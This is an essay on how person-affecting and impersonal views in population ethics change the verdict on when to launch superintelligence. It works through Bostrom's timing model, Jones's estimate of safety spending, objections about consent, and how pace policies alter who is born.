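# Person-affecting views and the pace of AI: how the verdict depends on who counts

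## Who counts when the pace of AI is decided

Person-affecting views are a family of positions in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. They share the idea that morality concerns how people fare, and that having more people is not good in itself. More exactly, a view is person-affecting if it permits us to create people who would have good lives but does not require it, all else equal. On impersonal views, by contrast, the good life a possible person would lead counts in favour of creating her, much as the pain a drug would relieve counts in favour of giving the drug.

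The dispute matters for how fast to build advanced AI, because haste and delay can each lead to deaths, but of different people. Suppose that developers could soon launch a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything. If they launch it now, there is some probability that it kills everyone. If they wait, safety research could lower that probability, but people will keep dying of old age and of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and models when to operate. It puts the current toll at 170,000 deaths a day. At that rate, about 124 million people would die during a two-year wait. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a superintelligence would prevent, since some are accidents and new treatments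 take time to reach patients, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on the deaths caused by delay than to an estimate of them.

As of December 2026, the public argument is about how much to slow AI and who should enforce the slowdown. In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. At the end of November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation to the same end and called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days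 before a company may use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, and that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people, and proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold of capability. Others want to go much further. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence permanently and a new seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, and cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry, though he and the heads of the large AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September. Democrats take over Congress in the new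 year with several bills in circulation but no consensus on which ideas should become law.

Amodei also sees the case against delay. His father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later, and a delay of a year or two could mean that some patients miss a cure. But a catastrophe would kill the eight billion people now alive and also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. Moral views differ on how much that further loss matters, if at all. Bostrom told *Wired*, in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, that his paper is about what would be best for the "currently existing human population". In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had meant to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective as well, but dropped this to keep the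 text from getting longer. His results therefore concern only people alive now, and anyone who wants to use them has to decide whether that is the right group.

### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the person-affecting view its slogan in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Curing a sick child is an example of the first, and having a child who will flourish is an example of the second. On Narveson's view, a couple may have such a child, but the child's future happiness gives them no moral reason to do so.

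The slogan is hard to turn into a theory. In *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, Hilary Greaves states it as a principle of neutrality, on which adding a person to the world while leaving everyone else's well-being unchanged makes the world neither better nor worse. The natural reading is that the worlds with and without the extra person are exactly equally good, but the philosopher John Broome showed that neutrality has to mean something else. Suppose we could create a person with a well-being of 5, or the same person with a well-being of 100. If each of these worlds were exactly as good as the one in which she never lives, they would be exactly as good as each other. But the second is plainly better, because she is far better off in it.

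Many defenders of person-affecting views base them on two claims about what "better" means. The first, the person-affecting restriction, holds that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for some person. The second holds that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would have to be worse for her, but in a world without her there is nobody for it to be worse for. Together, the two claims imply that adding a happy life does not in itself make an outcome better. Elliott Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* reports that part of the appeal of this reasoning is that theories that violate the restriction can seem to treat people as mere containers for value. Among the doubters it reports are Greaves and Cusbert, who argue that the argument about non-existence fails.

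Thornley rejects person-affecting views, but he explains clearly what they protect against. In one of his cases, a donor has $4,500 to give to one of two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation would use it to save a child, who would live another 70 good years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would use it to raise the probability that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival means a future of 10¹⁷ good lives of 70 years each, the second gift yields ten extra lives in expectation, or 700 years of good life, ten times as much as the first. The nuclear charity is therefore the better choice under expected total utilitarianism, the impersonal view on which we should maximise the expected sum of everyone's welfare. The same reasoning can justify very large sacrifices by the living. In another of Thornley's cases, all of us would have to make our lives barely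 worth living to raise the probability of a long and good future by less than one in a million. Many people think a theory with this consequence must be mistaken. Person-affecting views offer a reason, which is that most of those 10¹⁷ people need never exist, and not creating them wrongs no one.

### Whose welfare a view leaves out

The child with malaria differs from the people of the far future in that she is alive now, will exist whatever the donor does, and is an actual person. Each of these facts can serve as the test for whose welfare counts, and each gives a different view.

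Under presentism, only people alive when we make the decision count. The view is appealing because living people already have plans, relationships and bodies to lose, and they can ask us to justify what we do to them. But it does badly as a general theory. Greaves asks us to choose between two futures for an equal number of people not yet born, one blissful and the other hellish. Presentism rates the two futures equally good because it gives no weight to anybody in either. She finds few if any serious defenders of presentism among philosophers, yet people very often frame the question of AI timing as "what is best for everyone alive today".

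Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whichever option we choose. Its appeal is that it fixes the worst problem with presentism by counting future people whom our choice will merely help or harm, while still excluding contingent people, whose existence depends on our choice. Peter Singer has discussed it sympathetically as "the prior existence view", and David Heyd has argued for it.

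Actualism counts people who exist or will in fact exist, and leaves out those who merely could have existed. People find it attractive because it counts everyone who will ever suffer or benefit from a decision. Greaves thinks it is perhaps the most popular of these three views. The problem is that our choice determines who will exist, so it can also change the standard by which we judge that choice.

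Necessitarianism gives odd results when there are more than two options. Suppose that a person will live if we choose A or B but not if we choose C. Because her existence depends on the choice, a necessitarian ignores her welfare even in ranking A against B, though she lives in both. If C is removed, her welfare counts again. Decisions about AI can easily take this form. If the options are to launch now, to pause for two years or to pause for five, a necessitarian ignores the welfare of a child who would be born during either pause but not after an immediate launch, even in judging which pause is better. Comparativism avoids this by comparing outcomes two at a time and giving full weight, within each pair, to everyone who lives in both. Harm-minimisation views instead measure how far each person who exists in an outcome falls short of the best life that any option offered her, and rank highest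 the outcome with the smallest total shortfall. A person we never create suffers no shortfall, so these views do not require us to create her.

Necessitarianism, actualism and the comparative views all have narrow and wide versions. Thornley explains the difference with a choice between creating Healthy, who would have a well-being of 100, and creating a different person, Unhealthy, whose life would be barely worth living, at 1. Narrow views permit either, because neither person exists independently of our choice, and Unhealthy cannot complain that we made her worse off when she would otherwise never have lived. People are drawn to narrow views because these views stay faithful to the person-affecting restriction. Wide views require us to create Healthy. They treat the two as counterparts, as though one person would receive either 100 or 1, and the versions in the literature typically pair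 as many people in this way as they can. Their appeal is the verdict itself, since most people think it plainly wrong to create the worse life when creating the better one would burden nobody. But creating Healthy is better for no one, so requiring it is hard to square with the restriction that motivated the whole family of views. Presentism has no narrow and wide versions, because it excludes future people whether or not they have counterparts.

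Person-affecting views also differ on whether creating someone with a good life can justify making someone else worse off. Suppose that creating Vivianne would lower the well-being of Nicholas, who exists either way, from 100 to 99. Hard views forbid creating her, however wonderful her life would be. Soft views permit it if her life would be good enough, but never require it. Many defenders of person-affecting views add the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we must not create miserable people but need not create happy ones.

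### Ana, Ben and Cara

Three hypothetical people illustrate these differences. Ana is alive now. Ben will be born in two years, but only if there is a pause. Cara will be born in two years, but only if developers launch AI now and humanity survives. At most one of Ben and Cara will be born, because a policy this large changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and a child conceived at a different time is a different child. Philosophers call this the non-identity effect. Assume that Ben and Cara would both have lives well worth living.

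There are then three possible outcomes. Under a pause, Ana and Ben live. If developers launch now and all goes well, Ana and Cara live. If they launch now and the AI kills everyone, Ana dies early and neither child is ever born. For each outcome, the table lists the people whose welfare a view counts in judging the choice if that outcome occurs.

| View | Pause | Launch now, humanity survives | Launch now, everyone dies |
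|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Necessitarianism (narrow) | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Actualism (narrow) | Ana, Ben | Ana, Cara | Ana |
| Wide views | Ana, and Ben as Cara's counterpart | Ana, and Cara as Ben's counterpart | Ana |
| Impersonal views | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana, Ben, Cara |

Ana appears everywhere, including the column in which she dies, because a person counts as existing in an outcome if she lives at any time in it. All three people appear throughout for impersonal views because those views count a good life that never happens as a loss, so the people who would have led one still matter to the choice.

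Presentism and necessitarianism give identical rows here only because the example leaves out people who are not yet born but will exist whichever option is chosen, such as a child due next week. A presentist would leave her out because she is not alive when the decision is made, but a necessitarian would count her. The two views can also diverge over time. After two years of pausing, Ben is alive, and a presentist who decides again at that point has to count him.

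Actualism is the only person-affecting view in the table that adds a new person without requiring a counterpart. Before the decision is made, an actualist can say that Ana counts but not whether Ben or Cara does.

Wide views face a difficulty that the table does not show. Ben has a counterpart in Cara only if a launch would have gone well. If it would have gone badly, there is no second child to match him with, and he is an extra person whom nobody had to create. A real decision-maker does not know how a launch would go. Thornley notes that how person-affecting views should handle risky choices of any kind is still an open question, so whether a wide view counts Ben fully, partly or not at all depends on how the theory is extended to cover risk.

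Counting Ben does not make him safe either, because a pause ends with a launch, and he will be alive to face whatever risk remains. He will then be in the position Ana is in now. He could gain a long life if the launch goes well, or lose the rest of an ordinary one if it does not.

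## People alive today: the extinction risk they would accept and how long they would wait

People alive now, like Ana in the example, count on every view, so this section starts with them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a presentist standpoint and works out which launch date would give them the longest lives on average. The copy on his website is a working paper labelled version 1.0, and the forum version links there for any revision. On the website he calls it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum post he calls it only "plausible".

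### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the problem compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left, which Bostrom gets by rounding the difference between life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant risk, a person could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

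If x is the probability of failure, launching now gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is therefore better whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%.

If years before and after launch are equally good, the limit depends only on the ratio between the two lifespans. If ageing resists treatment and success adds only 20 years, people can expect 60 years instead of 40, and the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If each year after launch is also worth two of today's, the limit rises to 66.7% with a 60-year lifespan and 98.6% with a 1,400-year one.

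Somebody unsure which lifespan to expect will still have a limit near the top of this range. If they give 1,400 years a one-in-ten chance and 60 years a nine-in-ten chance, the average after a successful launch is 194 years, and the limit is 79%. The small chance of a very long life accounts for most of that average, so a presentist who maximises expected years can doubt the medical promise quite strongly and still accept a high risk.

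### How long to wait

If safety research lowers the extinction risk, launching later may be better than launching now or never, and the question is how long to wait. Bostrom models this with two constant death rates: m₀, which is 1/40 (2.5%) a year before launch, and m₁, which is 1/1,400 a year after a successful launch. The risk starts at p₀, and research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, so the risk of launching after t years is p₀e^(−rt). If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

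The expected number of years a person has left, if launch comes after t years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term covers the years before launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date is the one at which a little more waiting gains as much as it loses. Call the risk at that date P. Over a further year, a living person faces a chance m₀ of dying and losing what the launch was worth to her, which is (1 − P)/m₁ years. In return she gets one more year of ordinary life, and the risk falls by rP, which is worth rP/m₁ years. (These are rates, so the sums are exact for a very short wait.) The two sides balance when

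m₀(1 − P)/m₁ = 1 + rP/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in P gives

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The starting risk p₀ has dropped out. Whenever waiting pays at all, people alive today should wait until the risk has fallen to P and launch then, whether it began at 30% or at 99%. If it is already below P, they should launch at once. The starting risk affects only how long the fall takes:

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

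If the risk falls by 10% a year, P is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. A starting risk of 50% takes about 9.4 years to fall to that level, and a starting risk of 20% takes about 0.7 years. The table gives the same calculation for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch, if waiting pays | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 31.4 years |
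| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

All but one of these waits match the table in Bostrom's forum post. For progress of 1% a year, his table has 14.3 years at starting risks of both 80% and 95%. The formula gives 14.3 and 31.4, so the repeated number looks like a copying error. A line in his derivation with discounting also has the wrong sign, though the final formula is right. Neither mistake affects his argument, but the corrected wait is more than twice as long in the kind of case that worries pessimists, where risk is high and research is slow.

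The wait is longest when safety progress is slow but still worth waiting for. Very fast progress lowers the risk enough within a year or two, while very slow progress lowers it too little to make up for the years people lose by waiting. If progress cuts the risk by 1% a year, the best choice for people alive today is to launch immediately at a 50% risk of extinction.

The 97% limit and the 18.6% risk at launch come from the same formula. If research achieves nothing, r is zero and P becomes (m₀ − m₁)/m₀, which is 97.1%. Below that limit, launching now is better than never launching, but 97% is the risk present people should accept only if delay makes nothing safer. When waiting does reduce the risk, launching now is better than launching slightly later only once the risk has fallen to 18.6%. With a starting risk of 50%, never launching gives 40 expected years, launching at once gives 700,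 and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. Waiting 25 years would bring the risk down to 3.6%, but nearly half of the people alive now would have died by then in the model, and the average drops to about 740.

Launching somewhat earlier or later than these optimal times changes the expected total only slightly. With a starting risk of 20%, an immediate launch gives 1,120 expected years, and the best wait, eight months, adds less than one. Waiting five years reduces the best total by only about 2% and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% at eight months to 11.8%. So under the model, present people have a strong reason to avoid waiting many decades but only a weak one to prefer eight months to five years.

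The most doubtful input is the death rate before launch. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts the deaths far too early. It implies that 200 million of the eight billion people now alive would die in the next year, when the actual figure, at 170,000 a day, is 62 million, or about 0.8%. Most people face low death rates for decades and then steeply rising ones. The balance above holds for any death rate that people alive today face as a group at launch, so it is easy to redo. Their rate will climb from 0.8% as they age, and 1% is a fair rough value for the next decade or two. With that value, and with risk still falling 10% a year, the risk at launch is 8% instead of 18.6%. The wait from a starting risk of 50% grows from 9.4 years to about 17, and the wait from 20% grows from eight months to nearly nine years. These changes come only from the death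 rate, since the calculation still counts the same people and gives the same weight to each year of their lives.

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and the size of this correction supports that advice. The general conclusion still holds. If success would bring very long lives, people alive today do best with a delay of years or perhaps a couple of decades, and they should accept a risk that would look reckless in any other technology. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs a similar trade-off for humanity as a whole and finds that even then, risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble, and that actors who value only their own survival should accept more.

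### Discounting, better lives and caution

In the basic model, the thousandth year of life is worth exactly as much as the coming year. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in three cumulative steps. The waits below are his and assume a risk that falls by 10% a year. The now-or-never limits follow from his formulas.

| Model | Now-or-never limit | Wait from 50% | Wait from 20% | Risk at launch, from 50% |
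|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 9.4 years | 8 months | 18.6% |
| With 3% yearly discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 2.6 years | 15.1% |
| And life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | none | 24.7% |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 8.4 years | 1.1 years | 20.6% |

Discounting here means pure time preference, caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. Its largest effect is to lower the 97% extinction risk that people would otherwise accept. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a lifespan of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already have are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. Discounting also delays the best launch, because it adds the discount rate ρ to the denominator of the formula for the risk at launch, which becomes (m₀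 − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r). When progress is slow, the delay can be very long. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years. By then about 97% of the people the model counts would be dead, so for this group as a whole the result is close to never launching.

Whether people should discount their own future in this way is debatable. The discount rate stands in for a judgement about how much a life in the year 3000 would mean to someone alive now, and the now-or-never limit varies by more than 50 percentage points depending on that judgement.

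People accept more risk and wait less if life after launch will be better, but only up to a point. Once that life is good enough, the years before launch hardly matter and the aim is to reach it alive, so making it better still adds no urgency. With 3% discounting and risk falling 10% a year, the risk at launch never rises above 34%, even if life after launch is ten thousand times better. A better life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life is equally good before and after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years, given a 50% starting risk. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life.

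The last row allows for people who would rather keep the years they have than gamble them for more. Few of us would accept a coin flip that either doubles our remaining years or kills us now. To capture this, Bostrom values a total of x years at x^0.74, up to a constant factor, using an exponent from the middle of the range health economists have estimated. Doubling your years then raises their value by only 67%, so the coin flip is a bad bet. Under this rule the risk at launch does depend somewhat on the starting risk, since a failure after several more years of life is less bad than an immediate one. The risk at launch is 17.9% if the starting risk is 20%, and 21.6% if it is 99%.

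This is mild risk aversion. Leaving discounting aside, someone with an exponent of 0.74 would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and twice her remaining life, but would accept if the prize were more than about 2.6 times her remaining life. With 40 years left, she would accept an even chance of death or a little over 100 more years. Many people would surely refuse that gamble, and nobody has reliable evidence on how we would value centuries of extra life. The finding that risk aversion changes little assumes risk aversion this mild.

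### Quickly to capability, then a pause

In practice developers cannot launch superintelligence today, and safety research will not proceed at one steady rate. The two-phase model therefore splits the time before launch into two periods. During phase 1, no system is capable enough to launch, and researchers can study only weaker precursors. Phase 2 begins when such a system exists, and researchers can then test it, restrict it and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of phase 2, followed by diminishing returns. In his scenarios the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

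The first 1.3 years of phase 2 cut the risk roughly in half. His best pauses cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years because progress in reducing the risk abruptly slows at those points. If the capable system already exists and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause in his more pessimistic scenario is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 26%. If the starting risk is 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years.

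Bostrom's advice to hurry also comes from the two-phase model. Suppose the capable system would arrive in ten years by default, with risk starting at 50% and falling 5% a year until it arrives. If a decision-maker could shorten phase 1 at will, the best plan for people alive today would be to skip it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of the default date. That means accepting a 26% risk after 1.3 years instead of about 16% after 11 years. Bostrom summarizes the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

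The second half of the phrase is better supported than the first. Time spent with the real system plausibly improves safety more than the same time beforehand, and this holds on any view about who counts. The case for haste also assumes that the windfall is just as large however quickly developers build the system. In the model, shortening phase 1 loses only the slow progress that would have happened during it. The case is weaker if researchers need those years to learn how to use the windfall, or if it takes those years to set up the institutions that would have to enforce a pause.

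The best pause gets shorter if ordinary death rates rise and longer if they fall. If mortality doubled once the capable system existed, for example because weaker AI had spread the means to make biological weapons, the pause at a starting risk of 80% would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6 in the same scenario. If mortality fell at once to the level expected after launch, the pause would grow to 18 years. A long wait could make sense even before a breakthrough happened. If we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, most of us could expect to live to see a launch 50 years away, and fewer people would die during the wait than in ten years under present conditions. Bostrom thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away, but he gives no probability for them. That is a serious gap, because this possibility would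 do the most to reduce the harm of a long delay to the people he counts.

Bostrom also considers a variant in which the launch decision depends on test results. The initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and delay after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years at slightly higher risk. The gains are small, at most 3.6% in the model's measure of value, partly because he assumes that tests are rare and rather insensitive. The policy helps only if those in charge would actually delay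 after a failed test.

### Old and young, badly off and well off

The calculations so far assumed that everyone has 40 years left to live, but people's remaining years differ, so their interests in the launch date conflict. Under the formula, again with risk falling 10% a year from 50%, someone with ten years left does best if launch comes after about four months, at a risk of 48%, while someone with 60 years left does best with a wait of nearly 13 years, at a risk of 13%. Both figures are crude because they assume constant death rates, but the difference between them is real. The very sick and the very poor also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a good one.

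Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, a position philosophers call prioritarianism, strengthens the case for speed. He does not calculate how much this would shorten the wait. The effect depends on how we measure who is worse off. Counting the years people have left gives the old priority and makes an earlier launch look better, while counting the years they have already lived gives the young priority and makes it look worse. Bostrom rejects the second measure. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but there is one dose of a therapy that would let either of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it. Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans, which in rich countries gives the old priority over most of the young, because the young will probably live longer thanks to decades of ordinary medical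 progress.

A different measure, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", would significantly lengthen the best wait. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little, so the young have much to lose from an early launch and the old have little to gain. Bostrom thinks the idea appeals to us mainly because old age today brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value the time they have, but we can learn little from it about whether a person of 90 would want another thousand years, or whether anyone should weigh such years heavily against a 15-year-old's chance of reaching 70.

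### What the averages leave out

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. Critics have used this against his argument. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no different from the certain death of 97% of people while the rest live for 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years each, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise expect. Hardly anyone would kill 97% of humanity to benefit the other 3%, so it is hard to see why the gamble should be any more attractive, particularly as it would probably leave no one alive.

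He has replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that reading it as showing what risk is acceptable would be highly misleading. He also sees two possible differences between the cases. Killing people at random may be worse than letting a technology proceed, even if the totals match. And people who care about equality may object more to an outcome in which a lucky few survive than to one in which everybody shares the same fate. The point about equality does separate the cases. The point about killing is weaker, because in a launch with a known 18.6% risk, a few people would also be imposing that risk on everybody else. The objection applies at that figure too. If it would be monstrous to kill 18.6% of the world so that the rest could live for centuries, a gain in average life expectancy alone cannot make an equal risk to everyone acceptable.

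The analogy with surgery fails on consent. A surgeon who operated without the patient's consent because the expected life-years favoured it would be committing an assault. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and calls the omission elitist. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks it reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also objects that Bostrom's paper replaces what people want with a measure of their well-being. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would take for a life of a thousand years, would reject the question with an expletive before they got as far as 1%.

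The paper has a partial answer on preferences. Old people may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and young people an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and Bostrom thinks that these wishes "might total up to roughly a wash". As Häggström points out, this covers only concern for others who are alive today. On consent, the paper could have replied that delay is also imposed on people, since someone who dies in the seventh year of a pause did not agree to it either. But this supports a vote more than it supports a launch. Neither side can claim the agreement of people whom nobody has asked, and if most people would refuse the gamble after understanding it, a calculation of their interests is a poor excuse for their rulers to take it on their behalf. Häggström also suspects that Bostrom can promote haste while disowning it, since he can always describe his results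 as what follows from one moral view. The paper partly supports this suspicion, because its conclusion says that the analysis implies no particular policy and then offers "swift to harbor" as a practical upshot.

The calculations also assign a failed launch a value of zero, the same as being dead. A system that left people alive in a condition they considered worse than death, such as under a cruel ruler, would score below zero and lower the acceptable risk. But a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable risk. Bostrom mentions only this second possibility, and because of it he suggests that the tolerable probability of misalignment could be "plausibly as high as 100%" on the given assumptions.

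### Spending money instead of time

Besides waiting, people alive today can reduce the risk to themselves by funding faster safety research. In the timing model this raises r, the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk fell by 20% a year instead of 10%, from a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would shorten from 9.4 years to 7.3, and the risk at launch would still drop from 18.6% to 9.8%. Expected remaining life would rise from about 910 years to about 1,060, far more than anyone could gain by moving the launch date by a year or two.

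The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, estimates how much it would be worth paying. He takes the development of AI as given, gives no weight to future generations in his main results, and lets people give up some consumption now to lower a one-time risk of extinction about ten years away. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. A person who accepts that figure should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of US output per person, about $85,000. How much she should actually pay depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the optimal share of income s satisfies

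s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is about 180 times a year's consumption. With deliberately low guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

Jones's full calculation gives a much higher figure. The baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money could remove. Spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of the rest. On those assumptions, Americans should devote 15.8% of GDP to the problem every year for a decade. Because the true parameters are unknown, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. The average optimal share was 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce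 it, and at least 1% in 65% of them. Raising the top of the risk range to 10% lifted the average to 20.7%. For comparison, the US lost nearly 4% of GDP in responding to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

The estimate is weakest on effectiveness. Jones has no data on how far a given sum would reduce extinction risk, and he labels the paper preliminary. His numbers also come from American incomes and valuations of life, and he leaves out most of the benefits of AI. Including those benefits would raise the estimate, since people who expect to live for 1,400 years have more to protect.

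Comparing Jones's result with the timing model shows that whether to delay the launch and how much to spend on safety are separate questions, which public debate tends to merge. In Bostrom's table, if the starting risk is 1% and falls by 10% a year, people alive today do best to launch at once, because even a short delay would lose them more through deaths than it gained through safety. In Jones's model, at the same 1% risk, they would give up nearly a sixth of their income for a decade to make the launch safer. The two results are compatible because spending money on research does not reduce anyone's chance of living until the launch. A presentist who thinks the risk is low therefore has reason both to oppose a pause and to demand far more spending on safety.

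## Pace decisions change who is born: necessitarian and other narrow views

The timing calculations above exclude people not yet born. Necessitarianism can include them, even if they will live centuries from now, but only if they will exist whichever option we choose. A decision about the pace of AI changes which people are born, so hardly anyone born long afterwards meets this condition.

### How a policy changes who is born

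The argument behind the non-identity effect goes back to Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983). If your mother had conceived some months earlier or later, her child would have grown from a different egg and sperm, and you would never have existed. Parfit points out that even philosophers who think you could in principle have grown from other cells would admit that a child conceived in another month would not in fact have been you. Much smaller changes in timing are enough. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and according to *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019), a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to affect which of them fertilises the egg.

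Suppose a government announces a two-year pause in AI development. That evening, millions of people stay up later to follow the news, and some of them conceive a child an hour later than they would have, or not at all. Over the next few months, AI companies cancel jobs and building contracts, and an electrician who would have moved to Texas to wire a data centre stays in Ohio. She never meets the man she would have married in Texas, and has children with someone else. Couples who would be together with or without the pause still have their children at different times, because the pause changes their incomes, working hours and worries.

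Parfit's own example is a smaller disturbance, the early closing of television during the British miners' strike of 1974. Television closed down only an hour early, but this alone affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. Philosophers have mostly applied the point to energy and climate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* holds that any significant climate action today will affect the timing and manner of conception on a very wide scale. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a carbon policy under which the trillions of people who live two centuries or more from now are all different from those who would have lived without it. A policy that sped up or slowed down AI would disturb daily life at least as much.

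The changes also multiply. According to *How fragile was history?*, an essay on an online forum, a child who replaces another will have different descendants, and she will also slightly alter the days of the people around her, who will then conceive different children. Parfit at first compared the growing share of altered births to ripples in a pool. In his last, unfinished paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), he added that, unlike ripples, these effects do not diminish as they spread.

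### How fast the changes spread

Nobody has measured how long it takes for a policy to change everyone who is born. Parfit assumes that two centuries after a choice between two energy policies, nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. To make this plausible, he asks how many of us would still have been born if nobody had invented railways.

MacAskill and Mogensen offer a rough rule for much smaller actions, such as driving to the supermarket. If what you do affects 700,000 days of other people's lives in any way, you have probably altered a conception. This figure looks about thirty times too high. The world's eight billion people have roughly 130 million children a year, or 360,000 a day, which is one birth for every 22,000 person-days. On either figure, though, an AI policy would quickly change who is born. If news of a pause altered the day of only one person in a hundred,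 it would affect 80 million person-days on the first day. That is enough to change more than a hundred conceptions by their figure and about 3,600 by the corrected one. The policy would keep altering people's days for years, so a reasonable guess is that most conceptions would be different within months or a few years, with remote communities taking longer.

Some writers bring in chaos theory here, which MacAskill and Mogensen call a red herring. Systems that are not chaotic can also be sensitive to small differences, and chaotic systems often keep a stable overall pattern. Human history may also have a stable overall pattern. *How fragile was history?* notes that somebody else would eventually have discovered relativity without Einstein. Population growth may also be fairly predictable whoever is born. So we may be able to predict that a policy will make people in 2150 worse off without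 knowing who they will be.

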